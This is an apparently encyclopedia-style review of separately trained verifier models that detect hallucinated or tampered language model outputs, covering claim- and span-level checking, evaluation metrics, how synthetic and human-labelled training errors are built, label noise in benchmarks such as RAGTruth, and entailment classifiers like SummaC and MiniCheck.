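# Separately trained verifier models for detecting tampered or hallucinated language model outputs

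## What a separate verifier is and what it is asked to find

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A model summarising a contract may give a date that isn't in it, or cite a court case that never happened. Researchers call such made-up content hallucination. One way to catch it is to give the finished text to a second model that only looks for errors, called the verifier (many papers say "detector"). The model that wrote the text is called the generator.

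A separate verifier is a model with its own weights, which developers train to check text by giving it sound and faulty examples. It usually takes a source text, a question and the generator's answer, and returns a score, a yes-or-no label, or the answer with the faulty words marked. Because it uses nothing from the generator except the answer, one verifier can in principle check any generator. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) stress in *Grounding Probes* that this includes commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Whether the verifier stays accurate when the generator changes has to be measured.

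Most research deals with answers that should stick to a given source. The typical case is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents relevant to the question and the generator answers from them. An answer is grounded if those documents fully support it. Verifiers might also help against tampering, meaning a deliberate change to an output by a person, a program or another model, but far less research covers this.

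### One wrong date, three kinds of verdict

In an invented example, the source passage reads, "The Tarn Bridge opened in May 1931 and closed for repairs in 1974." Someone asks for both dates, and the generator answers, "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1937. It closed for repairs in 1974."

Errors like this are common. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models make mistakes especially often on numbers and dates. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives an early real example, in which a summarising program changed a news article's date for the game Space Invaders from the late 1970s to 1970.

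A response-level verifier gives the whole bridge answer a single verdict, "not grounded". A claim-level verifier checks the two sentences separately, rejecting the first and passing the second. A span-level verifier marks the exact text at fault, here the four characters "1937". *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a span by its start and end positions, so the correct output for this answer would be the pair [26, 30), counting characters from zero and excluding the end position. If no text is at fault, the correct output is an empty set.

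Claim-level verification has the most explicit definition. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document, and as hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misrepresents it, or can't be checked against it. To reach a verdict, *MiniCheck* (2024), a widely used claim checker, scores each pair of document and sentence and counts the sentence as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. If there are several documents, only one has to support the sentence.

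That procedure assumes that each sentence makes sense alone, but the second sentence of the bridge answer doesn't quite, because it doesn't say what "It" refers to. Some systems therefore rewrite claims to stand alone before checking them, or split them into smaller facts. Si and colleagues tried both methods with their own verifier and several others, and the scores barely changed. Splitting also requires many more checks. In an example from the *MiniCheck* paper, biographies of 110 to 150 words break into 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

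Fine-grained verdicts are easy to convert into coarse ones, but the conversion loses information. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) follows the usual rule, which labels a whole response hallucinated if it contains even one marked span of any kind. An answer with one wrong year then gets the same label as an answer that is entirely invented.

### Unsupported, false, or altered

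"Wrong" can mean three different things here, and a verifier needs different evidence for each.

The first is content that the source does not support. A verifier needs only the source to judge it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) follows a common division of this category into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which add something the source doesn't mention. The year 1937 is an intrinsic error. Naming the bridge's engineer would have been an extrinsic error, even if the name were correct.

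Content that is false about the world is a different target from content that the reference does not support. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two criteria formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it is hallucinated only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable statement that is untrue. The criteria agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail added, which only the faithfulness criterion flags. Valjakka and colleagues also had language models label 900 answers that people had already labelled for factual correctness. For most combinations of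 judge and generator, agreement with the human labels was higher when the prompt asked about factual correctness rather than faithfulness.

An answer can also be grounded but false. If the Tarn Bridge opened in 1932 but the source gives 1931, an answer of 1931 matches the source and is still wrong. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledged that their check measures adherence to the source and does not guarantee that the source is true.

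Many verifiers check only whether the source document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason. Earlier work had found that when summarising programs added something the document lacked, the addition was mostly inaccurate, so "unsupported" was a reasonable substitute for "false". That finding concerned the summarisers of around 2020, and it probably holds less well for today's models, which have learned far more correct background knowledge. But in a setting like contract review, an unsupported addition is a fault even if it is true.

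A verifier that judges truth directly needs its own knowledge or a way to look things up. To test stored knowledge, Qiu and colleagues planted errors in half of a set of Wikipedia passages and factual answers, then asked fourteen general language models to spot them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 84% accuracy, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, not far above guessing. Web search helped only partly. Some fields may have no settled answer to look up. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where accepted standards change and the right answer can depend on the case.

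Tampering is even harder to detect. Suppose the generator correctly wrote 1931, and a program sitting between it and the reader changed the year to 1937. The reader sees the same text as if the generator had made the error itself. A verifier with the source will flag the year, but it can't determine where the error came from. If the program had instead deleted the sentence about the repairs, the source would still support all the remaining text, so the verifier would flag nothing. Establishing that someone altered a text requires evidence about the original, such as a stored copy, a cryptographic signature, or some trace of the computation that produced it.

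*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes SVIP as a learned inspector that detects tampering and hallucination. The original paper, *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), addresses a narrower question, which is whether a hired computing provider ran the model the customer paid for or a cheaper one. Its method requires the provider to return a compressed form of the model's internal activations along with the text. *SVIP* also tests a classifier that sees only the text. Trained on 90,000 prompts to tell one model's output from that of six smaller models, this classifier rejected 36.1% of the genuine outputs and accepted 58.9% of the substitutes. Swapping a model is different from editing a sentence, so the result applies only loosely to tampering, but it gives little reason to expect that a verifier could determine from finished text alone how it was produced or altered.

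### Reading the scores

Five imaginary answers are enough to explain the few measures that recur in this field. A verifier gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two answers that contain an error, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three that don't.

The base rate is the share of answers that contain an error, here two in five, or 40%. Flagging every answer scored above 0.5 catches those at 0.9 and 0.6, of which only the first is bad. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore one half. Recall, the share of errors caught, is also one half. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low; here it is 0.5. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the verifier flags three answers, including both bad ones. Precision rises to two thirds, recall to 1, and F1 to 0.8, although the verifier itself hasn't changed.

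AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The example has six such pairs, and the bad answer scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the good answer scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

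Which verifier scores better can depend on which of the two kinds of measure is used. Rathmayr and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that work from a language model's internal activations as it processes the answer, and compared them with LettuceDetect, a verifier that marks unsupported spans in the text. The best probe had a higher AUROC than LettuceDetect (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). AUROC is more relevant for choosing the most suspicious answers to send to a human reviewer, and F1 for blocking answers automatically.

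Dong and colleagues compute precision and recall for spans over characters. If a verifier marks "in 1937" where the true error is "1937", four of the seven characters it marked are correct. Precision is 4/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.73. If it marks the whole first sentence, F1 falls to 0.23, even though a human reader would find the error just as quickly. This strictness is part of why span scores look so much worse than response scores. On the same test set, Dong and colleagues report that LettuceDetect's larger version scores 79.2 out of 100 for whole responses and 58.9 for spans.

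The base rate of hallucination varies widely between generators. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 human-annotated responses. An F1 measured at one base rate does not carry over to another. For example, the F1 of the probe by Rathmayr and colleagues dropped to about 0.40 on the two generators that erred roughly 10% of the time.

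### Why not use something simpler?

Training a separate model takes labelled examples and effort, and there are three obvious ways around it.

The generator can check its own answer without a new model, but it has to detect mistakes it has just made. Dong and colleagues object that a model has conflicting roles when it evaluates its own output. The *MiniCheck* paper puts the added cost at up to ten times.

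Another option is to ask the generator the same question several times and compare the answers, on the theory that invented details will vary and facts will not. Rathmayr and colleagues cite one well-known version that takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method also misses any error that the generator makes every time.

The strongest alternative to a trained verifier is a large general model prompted to act as a judge, with no special training. Across twelve test sets, the verifier of Si and colleagues averaged 86.4 on macro-F1 (F1 calculated separately for faithful and hallucinated claims, then averaged), against 86.1 for GPT-5.2, a leading general model when they ran the test in late 2025. That difference is too small to show that the verifier is more accurate, and newer general models have appeared since. But the verifier was much cheaper, at about $0.10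 to check 1,200 samples, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Prompted judges have also been worse at locating the exact error. In the span-level comparison by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 71% of the faulty text, but only 31% of the text it marked was faulty.

### From entailment checkers to verifiers that reason

The first of these verifiers checked summaries. In 2019 Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, a classifier trained on sentences that they had corrupted by rule, such as by swapping a name or a number. Its accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 74%, compared with about 52% for models trained on standard data for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). In 2021 Laban and colleagues showed that entailment models had failed largely because people gave them whole documents. Their system, SummaC, compared texts sentence by sentence and combined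 the scores. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. From 2024 researchers turned to answers based on retrieved documents. *RAGTruth* supplied human-marked errors from real generators, and *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4's accuracy with a model of 770 million parameters at one four-hundredth of the cost. LettuceDetect, trained on the *RAGTruth* annotations, came a year later. Since 2025 several verifiers have written out a chain of reasoning before deciding. The one by Si and colleagues also explains its verdict to the user. Dong and colleagues credit RL4HS with being the first to apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to marking hallucinated spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains the detector against a model that learns to produce hallucinations for it to find.

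## Where the training examples come from

To train a verifier, developers need many texts with known errors and many without. Some developers create injected errors by planting mistakes in correct text. Others collect natural errors by having people or models mark what is wrong in answers that generators produced in ordinary use.

Verifiers are ultimately meant to catch natural errors, but these take a lot of work to find, and more as generators improve. In the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, GPT-4 made a mistake in only 48 of 989 answers, so annotators had to read about twenty answers for every faulty one. Planted errors don't require this search, because whoever plants an error already knows its label and exact span. A rule-based program, a language model or, in some work on computer code, a person can plant the errors.

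### Changing correct text by rule

The simplest injector is a program that edits words. The one behind FactCC swapped pronouns and added negations as well as changing names and numbers. Suppose the source on the Tarn Bridge also contains the sentence "In 1974 the county hired Ada Holm to repair the old bridge." Rules of this sort could turn it into any of the following:

- "In 1974 the county hired Piet Maas to repair the old bridge." The program recognises a person's name and takes another one from a list.
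- "In 1979 the county hired Ada Holm to repair the old bridge." It changes a number.
- "In 1974 the county did not hire Ada Holm to repair the old bridge." It adds a negation.
- "In 1974 the county hired Ada Holm to repair the new bridge." It looks up an antonym.
- "In 1974 Ada Holm hired the county to repair the old bridge." It finds the subject and object of a verb and exchanges them.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) describe a modern version in detail in *Fact over Fiction*. They wanted to detect errors in machine translation from Sinhala into English, a language pair with no labelled data. Their program applied all of these changes except negation to correct English translations. It also had a translation model rewrite some sentences at a high randomness setting. About 43% of the 32,577 faulty rows contain two changes.

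Rules distort the mix of errors because each rule works only on certain sentences. A number change needs a number, and a role swap needs a verb with a noun on each side. In this dataset, the first change was an antonym in 39% of the faulty rows and a number in only 3%. Such data gives a verifier few examples of number errors, although Qiu and colleagues found that numbers are one of the weak spots of language models.

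The changes can also be the wrong size. One branch of the number rule adds or subtracts anything from 1 up to a fifth of the original value (or up to 10, if that is more). This range is sensible for a price, but it lets the year 1974 shift by up to 394 years, to anywhere between 1580 and 2368. If all shifts are equally likely, only about one in forty moves the year by ten or less. A statement that a county hired an engineer in 2211 is obviously wrong even without the source.

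Clues like that let a verifier score well without checking anything. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke measured the problem by training a detector on the English sentences alone, without the Sinhala source. It still reached an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.970 for the detector that saw both. They attribute this to cues such as antonym substitutions and the clumsy English of the random rewrites. When they removed the source at test time, the full detector's AUROC fell to 0.507, about chance, which shows that it used the source but doesn't rule out that it also used the other clues.

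Even the automatic labels can be wrong. For the random rewrites, the program finds errors by comparing the new sentence with the original word by word. It accepts a different word only if the spelling is similar, so "color" for "colour" passes, but "stated" for "said" counts as a hallucination. Deletions get no label because only words that are present can be labeled, so a verifier trained on this data isn't taught to notice omissions.

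### Changing the source and leaving the claim alone

One way to remove clues in the wording is to leave the claim unchanged and alter the document. *MiniCheck* built 14,000 training examples this way, half starting from claims and half from documents.

The claim-first method starts with a sentence that a person wrote, such as the one about Ada Holm, and goes through these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts. One of them is that the county hired Ada Holm.
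2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that prove it only in combination. Here they might be "The county gave the job to the winner of its tender" and "Ada Holm won the tender."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that mentions all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. Without the second sentence, nobody can tell whom the county hired. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim and the new document become an "unsupported" example.
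5. A program pairs each document with smaller claims made from some of the facts, and works out from the missing fact which of them still hold.

The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and only the document differs. A model that ignores the document has very little information for predicting the label, unlike the source-blind detector in the Sinhala experiment.

GPT-4's documents don't read quite like real ones, so the other half of the data starts from human-written texts. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. A program then deletes each sentence of that third in turn, and GPT-4 judges after each deletion whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two thirds, which sometimes support part of it by coincidence.

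The training labels depend on GPT-4's judgments, which are often wrong. Three of the developers labelled 80 examples and agreed on the right answers. The automatic labels matched those answers in 80% of the claim-first examples and 78% of the document-first ones, while individual human annotators matched them in 85% and 88%. Many of the disputed cases were matters of opinion. For example, one claim said that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, while the document said only that they lived there after the wedding.

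Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCG* that the claims are also too easy. They counted "hops", the links between people, places or things that a reader has to follow to confirm a claim. "Ada Holm repaired a bridge that opened in 1931" takes two hops, from Holm to the bridge and from the bridge to its opening. In MiniCheck's document-first data, 71% of the supported claims needed one hop. Among the supported claims that real generators wrote for *RAGTruth*, 43% to 51% needed one hop, depending on the task.

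Lei and colleagues address this by choosing the number of hops in advance. GPT-4o turns a document into a graph of entities and their relations, and a program picks out a chain of three or four links. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the whole chain, which gives a supported example. To make an unsupported example, it removes one link from the document and keeps the same claim. Lei and colleagues also make examples from existing sets of multi-step quiz questions by turning each question and its answer into a statement.

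No model has to judge whether a claim holds, and they argue that this lets the verifier become better than the model that made its training data. The averages fit that argument. With cut-offs tuned for each test set, their best model averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims), against 75.9% for GPT-4o and 74.1% for a model with the same base network trained on MiniCheck's data. Some labels may still be wrong, because if a document states a link twice and GPT-4o removes only one mention, the claim is still supported but is labelled unsupported.

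The harder examples only partly taught the verifier to combine evidence from different sentences. Lei and colleagues took claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence and deleted one of those sentences. Their best model then rejected 45% of the claims it had accepted with the full document, but still accepted the rest, which were no longer fully supported. Its MiniCheck counterpart rejected 38%.

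### Asking a language model for a particular kind of error

Rules can't generate the many mistakes that require understanding the sentence, but a language model can write them from a description. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took this approach furthest. It covers peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers, and uses the reviewed paper as the source.

The team began with nine broad kinds of error from earlier work. Three language models separately divided each kind into narrower ones, and the team kept those the models agreed on. The models also compared about 86,800 pairs of categories for overlap and flagged 434, which human experts then merged or kept apart. The finest level has 205 types of error, such as giving the wrong year for a citation.

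Two of the nine kinds, wrong numbers and wrong entities, resemble the rule-based changes above. A third covers misread idioms and ambiguous words. The other six are harder to produce by rule, as the bridge sentence shows:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | The statement is broader than the evidence | In 1974 the county hired Ada Holm to repair its bridges. |
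| Hyperbole | It exaggerates | In 1974 the county hired Ada Holm to rebuild the old bridge from the ground up. |
| Temporal | Tense, time or certainty is wrong | In 1974 the county was thinking of hiring Ada Holm to repair the old bridge. |
| False concatenation | It merges separate events | In May 1931 the county hired Ada Holm to repair the old bridge. |
| Reasoning error | It draws an unsupported conclusion | In 1974 the county hired Ada Holm because its own engineers had failed. |
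| Attribution failure | It credits the wrong source | According to Ada Holm, the county hired her in 1974 to repair the old bridge. |

To plant these errors, Lin and colleagues gathered 38,063 human-written reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine learning conferences. Some real reviews already contain mistakes, so they used only those whose main points agreed with the meta-review, the summary that a senior reviewer writes. A language model labelled the topic of each sentence, checked which types of error would fit, and rewrote the sentence to contain one of them. Finally, the model compared the old and new sentences and threw out the pair if they meant the same.

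That last comparison leaves out the paper, so it can show that the meaning changed but not that the new sentence is false. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper has no test on medical data, and the model changes "medical" to "legal". If the paper has no test on legal data either, the new complaint is correct, yet it goes into the dataset as a hallucination. Also, Qwen3-32B both writes the errors and checks them, so it may miss the same problems twice.

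Qiu and colleagues guard against that second weakness in HaluCheck, their set of about 43,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. Three large open models from different developers (Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick) each altered part of the data. All three then scored every altered text for qualities such as fluency and whether the change was a valid error, and a text stayed in the set only if all three scores were above a threshold. Si and colleagues filter their synthetic data by other criteria, and *Hallucination Self-Play* trains the injector to write harder errors.

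HaluCheck also starts from evidence about real mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured which kinds of names and figures language models tend to get wrong, then chose three patterns to imitate: attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, changing a number, and inventing a detail. Each pattern comes in three strengths. In an "obvious" case, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. In a "subtle" one, a song's 29-week run becomes 28 weeks and its catalogue number goes up by one. Part of the dataset consists of logs from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In these logs, the model introduces an error into one step, such as reporting an ID of 8 when the database returned 5, and adjusts the later steps to match.

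Human inspectors checked 100 samples from each part and found that about 98% of the changes to text were valid, compared with 92% for English agent logs and 84% for Chinese ones. The three strengths of error worked less well, since the subtle errors were not the hardest to detect. Averaged over fourteen language models, the detection rate in text was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Some subtle passages also contained invented details in addition to their small changes, which perhaps made them easier to detect.

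### Collecting real mistakes

*RAGTruth* is the main source of natural errors for verifiers that check answers against documents. It contains 2,965 inputs for three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a database record and some customer reviews, and summarising news. Six generators responded to every input, so differences in their error rates come from the generators and not from the difficulty of the inputs.

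Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each faulty span and sorted it into one of four types: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict with the source, evident baseless information, or subtle baseless information. Two people labelled every response, and a third review settled large differences. The two agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans. Exact span boundaries are evidently a matter of judgment, so a verifier can lose points on span scores for the same kind of disagreement that occurs between annotators.

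One of the marked errors shows how a natural mistake can happen. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best done between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The generated answer gave weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Every number and phrase in the answer appears in the source, but the phrase is paired with the wrong range. The closest match in the table above is false concatenation. A program that replaces numbers with new ones would never produce this error.

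Error rates by generator range from 13.5% to 65.9% overall, and they depend heavily on the task. These are the shares of responses with at least one marked error, worked out from the counts in the *RAGTruth* paper:

| Generator | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
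| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

The 4.4% figure for GPT-4 in the previous section comes from *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which counts 5,767 question-answering responses, while the original paper counts 5,934.

The very high rates for business descriptions partly reflect a labelling decision. Some fields in the database records are empty, and generators often treat an empty field as "no". If the field for outdoor seating was empty and the description said the restaurant had none, the annotators marked an error. They gave such spans an extra tag so that users can leave them out. Another tag covers additions that may well be true, such as the name of a local official that isn't in the source. Someone who wants a verifier to detect only falsehoods,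 not every unsupported claim, can use the tags to relabel the data.

*LUMINA* (2025) gives the standard split as 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. A verifier trained on this data learns about errors mostly from small open models, because about 93% of the marked spans come from Llama-2 and Mistral. The two GPT models account for a third of the responses but only about 7% of the marked spans. All six models date from 2023 and are several generations behind current ones.

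Language models can also do the labelling, which is cheaper. *LUMINA* describes HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles with answers written by three of the same open models. GPT-4o reasoned step by step to label which answers were hallucinated, and people verified its labels. If people check the labels only lightly, a verifier trained on them learns to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes.

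### How many labels are wrong

Human labels are also wrong surprisingly often. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from fourteen fact-checking test sets, including *RAGTruth*. It found that 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person could defend either answer.

They had already cleaned the data once, dropping about 42% of the original examples because a language model judged that the statement could not be verified as written. One dropped example was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is.

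Reading all 1,749 examples closely would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so four strong language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. Where at least one of them disagreed with the human label, three other model judges checked the explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Two researchers then reviewed each of the 344 cases in which all three judges approved the explanation, and the original label was clearly right in only 68, about one in five.

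Most ambiguity came from information that the document only implied, or from vague wording in the claim. Some cases depended on outside knowledge. One claim about Manchester United used the nickname "Red Devils", which the document did not explain, so a football fan would call the claim supported and another reader might not. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases involved rounding, such as "1000" for 1000.3.

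In the sample from one older set of news summaries, the number of "unsupported" labels fell from 47 to 21 after the cleanup. *RAGTruth* had far fewer errors. Seo and colleagues set aside seven of its 100 examples as ambiguous, and the "unsupported" count fell from 50 to 43. In both sets, the original annotators seem to have been too strict more often than too lenient.

Cleaning the labels changed how the verifiers ranked. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine systems on the original labels, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the clean set it ranked fifth, with a macro-F1 of 81.2 against 85.4 for o1. Its original rank depended in part on the ambiguous examples, which have no right answer. When those examples alone were scored by their original labels, MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 got 9.4.

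Some of that reversal may come from the method. The search for bad labels began with cases where large general models' answers differed from the labels, so it could find wrong labels that had lowered such models' scores but not ones that had lowered only MiniCheck's. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for flagging out of the ranking for this reason. But o1 is closely related to o3-mini, one of the four, and its answers probably differ from the labels in similar places. The 6.7% figure is also a minimum, because the search would have missed any wrong label that matched all four models' answers.

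Wrong labels do more harm in a test set than in training data. About one in five of MiniCheck's automatic training labels was wrong, and it still learned to match GPT-4. Random mistakes in training partly cancel out over thousands of examples. In a test set, even a few percent of wrong labels can exceed the difference in scores between two competing verifiers.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

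The strongest objection to injected errors comes from research on machine translation. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, who use such errors themselves, report the argument of Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023) that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from the ones translation systems really make. Swapping a name in a good translation doesn't reproduce the errors of real systems, which sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase or write a fluent sentence unrelated to the original.

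In answers based on documents, planted errors differ from real ones in other ways. Swaps and number changes mostly create contradictions, whereas the annotators of *RAGTruth* found baseless additions far more often than contradictions, especially in question answering. Planted errors also tend to affect one spot in otherwise correct text. Lin and colleagues concede that real hallucinations may involve failures of reasoning that such local edits can't easily imitate. In many synthetic sets, about half the examples are faulty, far more than a good generator produces. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that a threshold tuned on their balanced data raises too many alarms on real translations.

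Qiu and colleagues used several injectors and strict filters, which should at least remove the quirks of any single model. They checked for leftover traces by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text more accurately. The altered texts had almost the same perplexity as the originals in Chinese (16.74 against 16.67), but about 10% higher perplexity in English (12.14 against 11.05), so some trace remains.

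Across fourteen language models, accuracy on HaluCheck's planted errors correlated strongly with accuracy on natural ones, at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese. For agent logs, the correlation was only 0.17 for accuracy but much higher for recall. Planted errors in text are therefore good enough to show which of two general models is better at detecting errors.

Training on planted errors has given mixed results. Qiu and colleagues trained two smaller models on HaluCheck data, and both improved on HaluCheck's own test set. On outside tests, they improved for Chinese text but got worse for English text and agent logs. The wrong answers in the outside English test were also planted, written by a language model on request, so the gain did not carry over even from one collection of planted errors to another.

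Mixing natural errors into the training data is the obvious remedy, but there is little direct evidence on how much this helps. *MiniCheck*, which comes closest to providing it, trained its larger models on the 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment problems. People wrote the ANLI problems to fool earlier models, so they are not natural errors made by a generator.

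Even so, MiniCheck is the best evidence that a verifier trained on planted errors can find real ones. Its developers tested it on ten datasets that exclude injected errors and consist mostly of sentences from recent generators. When trained on the ANLI puzzles alone, the model averaged 59.9% balanced accuracy. Adding the synthetic examples raised the average to 74.7%. Seo and colleagues also got better results from a small verifier by adding synthetic examples that required several steps of reasoning. It improved on the hardest human-labelled tests and did no worse on the others.

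However, a verifier's performance depends heavily on how the errors in its training examples are made. MiniCheck also tested a shortcut in which GPT-4 wrote mistakes into summary sentences. A model trained on 7,000 of those examples did worse than guessing on held-out claim-first examples, where the claim stays the same and a piece of the evidence is missing. Spotting a mistake written into a sentence is apparently a different skill from noticing that a document no longer proves a correct one.

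## Verifiers that classify the text directly

The simplest verifier to train on labelled examples is a classifier that reads the source and the answer and returns only numbers. An entailment classifier returns the probability that the source supports a claim. A token classifier returns a probability for every word of the answer, so it can also show where the error is. Both kinds are small, usually under a billion parameters, and many can check an answer in a fraction of a second.

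### Scoring a claim against a source

Entailment data normally has three labels: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *MiniCheck* merges the last two into "unsupported", because contradictions are rare in its test sets.

The texts in this data are mostly single sentences, which is why entailment classifiers did badly on whole documents before SummaC. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. When they entered both texts whole, the classifier put the probability of support at 0.91. When they compared the texts one sentence at a time, it returned these scores:

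| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The highest number in each column is the best support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence: 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. An answer is only as well grounded as its weakest claim, so the strict way to combine the three is to take the lowest, 0.04. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that piece i of the source supports claim j, the score of the whole answer is

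S = minⱼ maxᵢ pᵢⱼ

Laban and colleagues took the average of the three instead, which gives 0.67. Across six sets of summaries, averaging reached 72.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 68.8% for taking the minimum. With the minimum, one mistakenly low score for a good sentence gives the whole summary a low score. But averaging can hide a bad sentence in a long answer. If nineteen sentences score 0.99 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.94. The summaries in these tests usually had three sentences or fewer, so the advantage of averaging may not hold for the much longer answers chatbots now give.

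### What gets lost in the splitting

Splitting the source can separate evidence that must be read together. Suppose an answer states that Ada Holm repaired a bridge that opened in 1931. One sentence of the source gives the opening date and another names Holm, so neither supports the whole claim. Even the highest score is low, so the verifier wrongly flags the claim.

Larger pieces reduce this problem. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model reads about 500 words at a time and splits text only between sentences. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, Laban and colleagues' system, SummaC, was faster and more accurate when given paragraphs instead of sentences. Evidence that lies far apart or in different documents remains a problem, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its test sets don't require a verifier to combine such evidence.

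A better-trained classifier also depends less on splitting the texts into sentences. Trained on one standard collection of entailment examples, Laban and colleagues' classifier scored 56.4% when comparing whole texts and 70.3% when comparing pairs of sentences. With a second collection added, it scored 72.1% either way. Its best result under the same scoring rule, 73.1%, came from comparing each summary sentence with the entire document.

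Scoring each claim by its highest-scoring piece of source, and the answer by its lowest-scoring claim, also compounds the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 1% of the time for each piece, and these mistakes are independent, the claim has a 26% chance of passing when there are thirty pieces. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, again independently, it rejects 19% of answers made up of four supported claims.

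Laban and colleagues designed a second version of SummaC to depend less on extreme scores. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%, but with a threshold tuned separately for each test set. On MiniCheck's collection of tests, the same system dropped from 71.3% with tuned thresholds to 62.1% with a fixed one, whereas MiniCheck's largest model lost only 0.4 points. The fixed-threshold figure is more realistic, because a company that installs a verifier for a new use often has no labelled examples for tuning.

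Splitting the answer also produces sentences that don't stand alone, such as "It closed for repairs in 1974". MiniCheck tested using GPT-4 to rewrite them, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Accuracy did not improve, and the MiniCheck models lost between 0.3 and 1.4 points. The paper suggests that a classifier can often guess what "it" means because retrieval has already found a document on the right subject. Splitting sentences into single facts also lowered the largest MiniCheck model's accuracy by 1.4 points.

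Many entailment classifiers also never receive the user's question, without which an answer such as "Yes, in 1931" can't be checked. In *VERITAS*, Ramamurthy, Rajeev and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller MiniCheck model that scored 73.1% on claims but between 50.0% and 63.8% on five sets of question-answering and dialogue examples. They then trained a network of the same size on a mixture that included questions and conversations, and the average over all six tests rose from 58.2% to 71.5%. The low scores therefore came largely from the training data and input format, not the size of the network.

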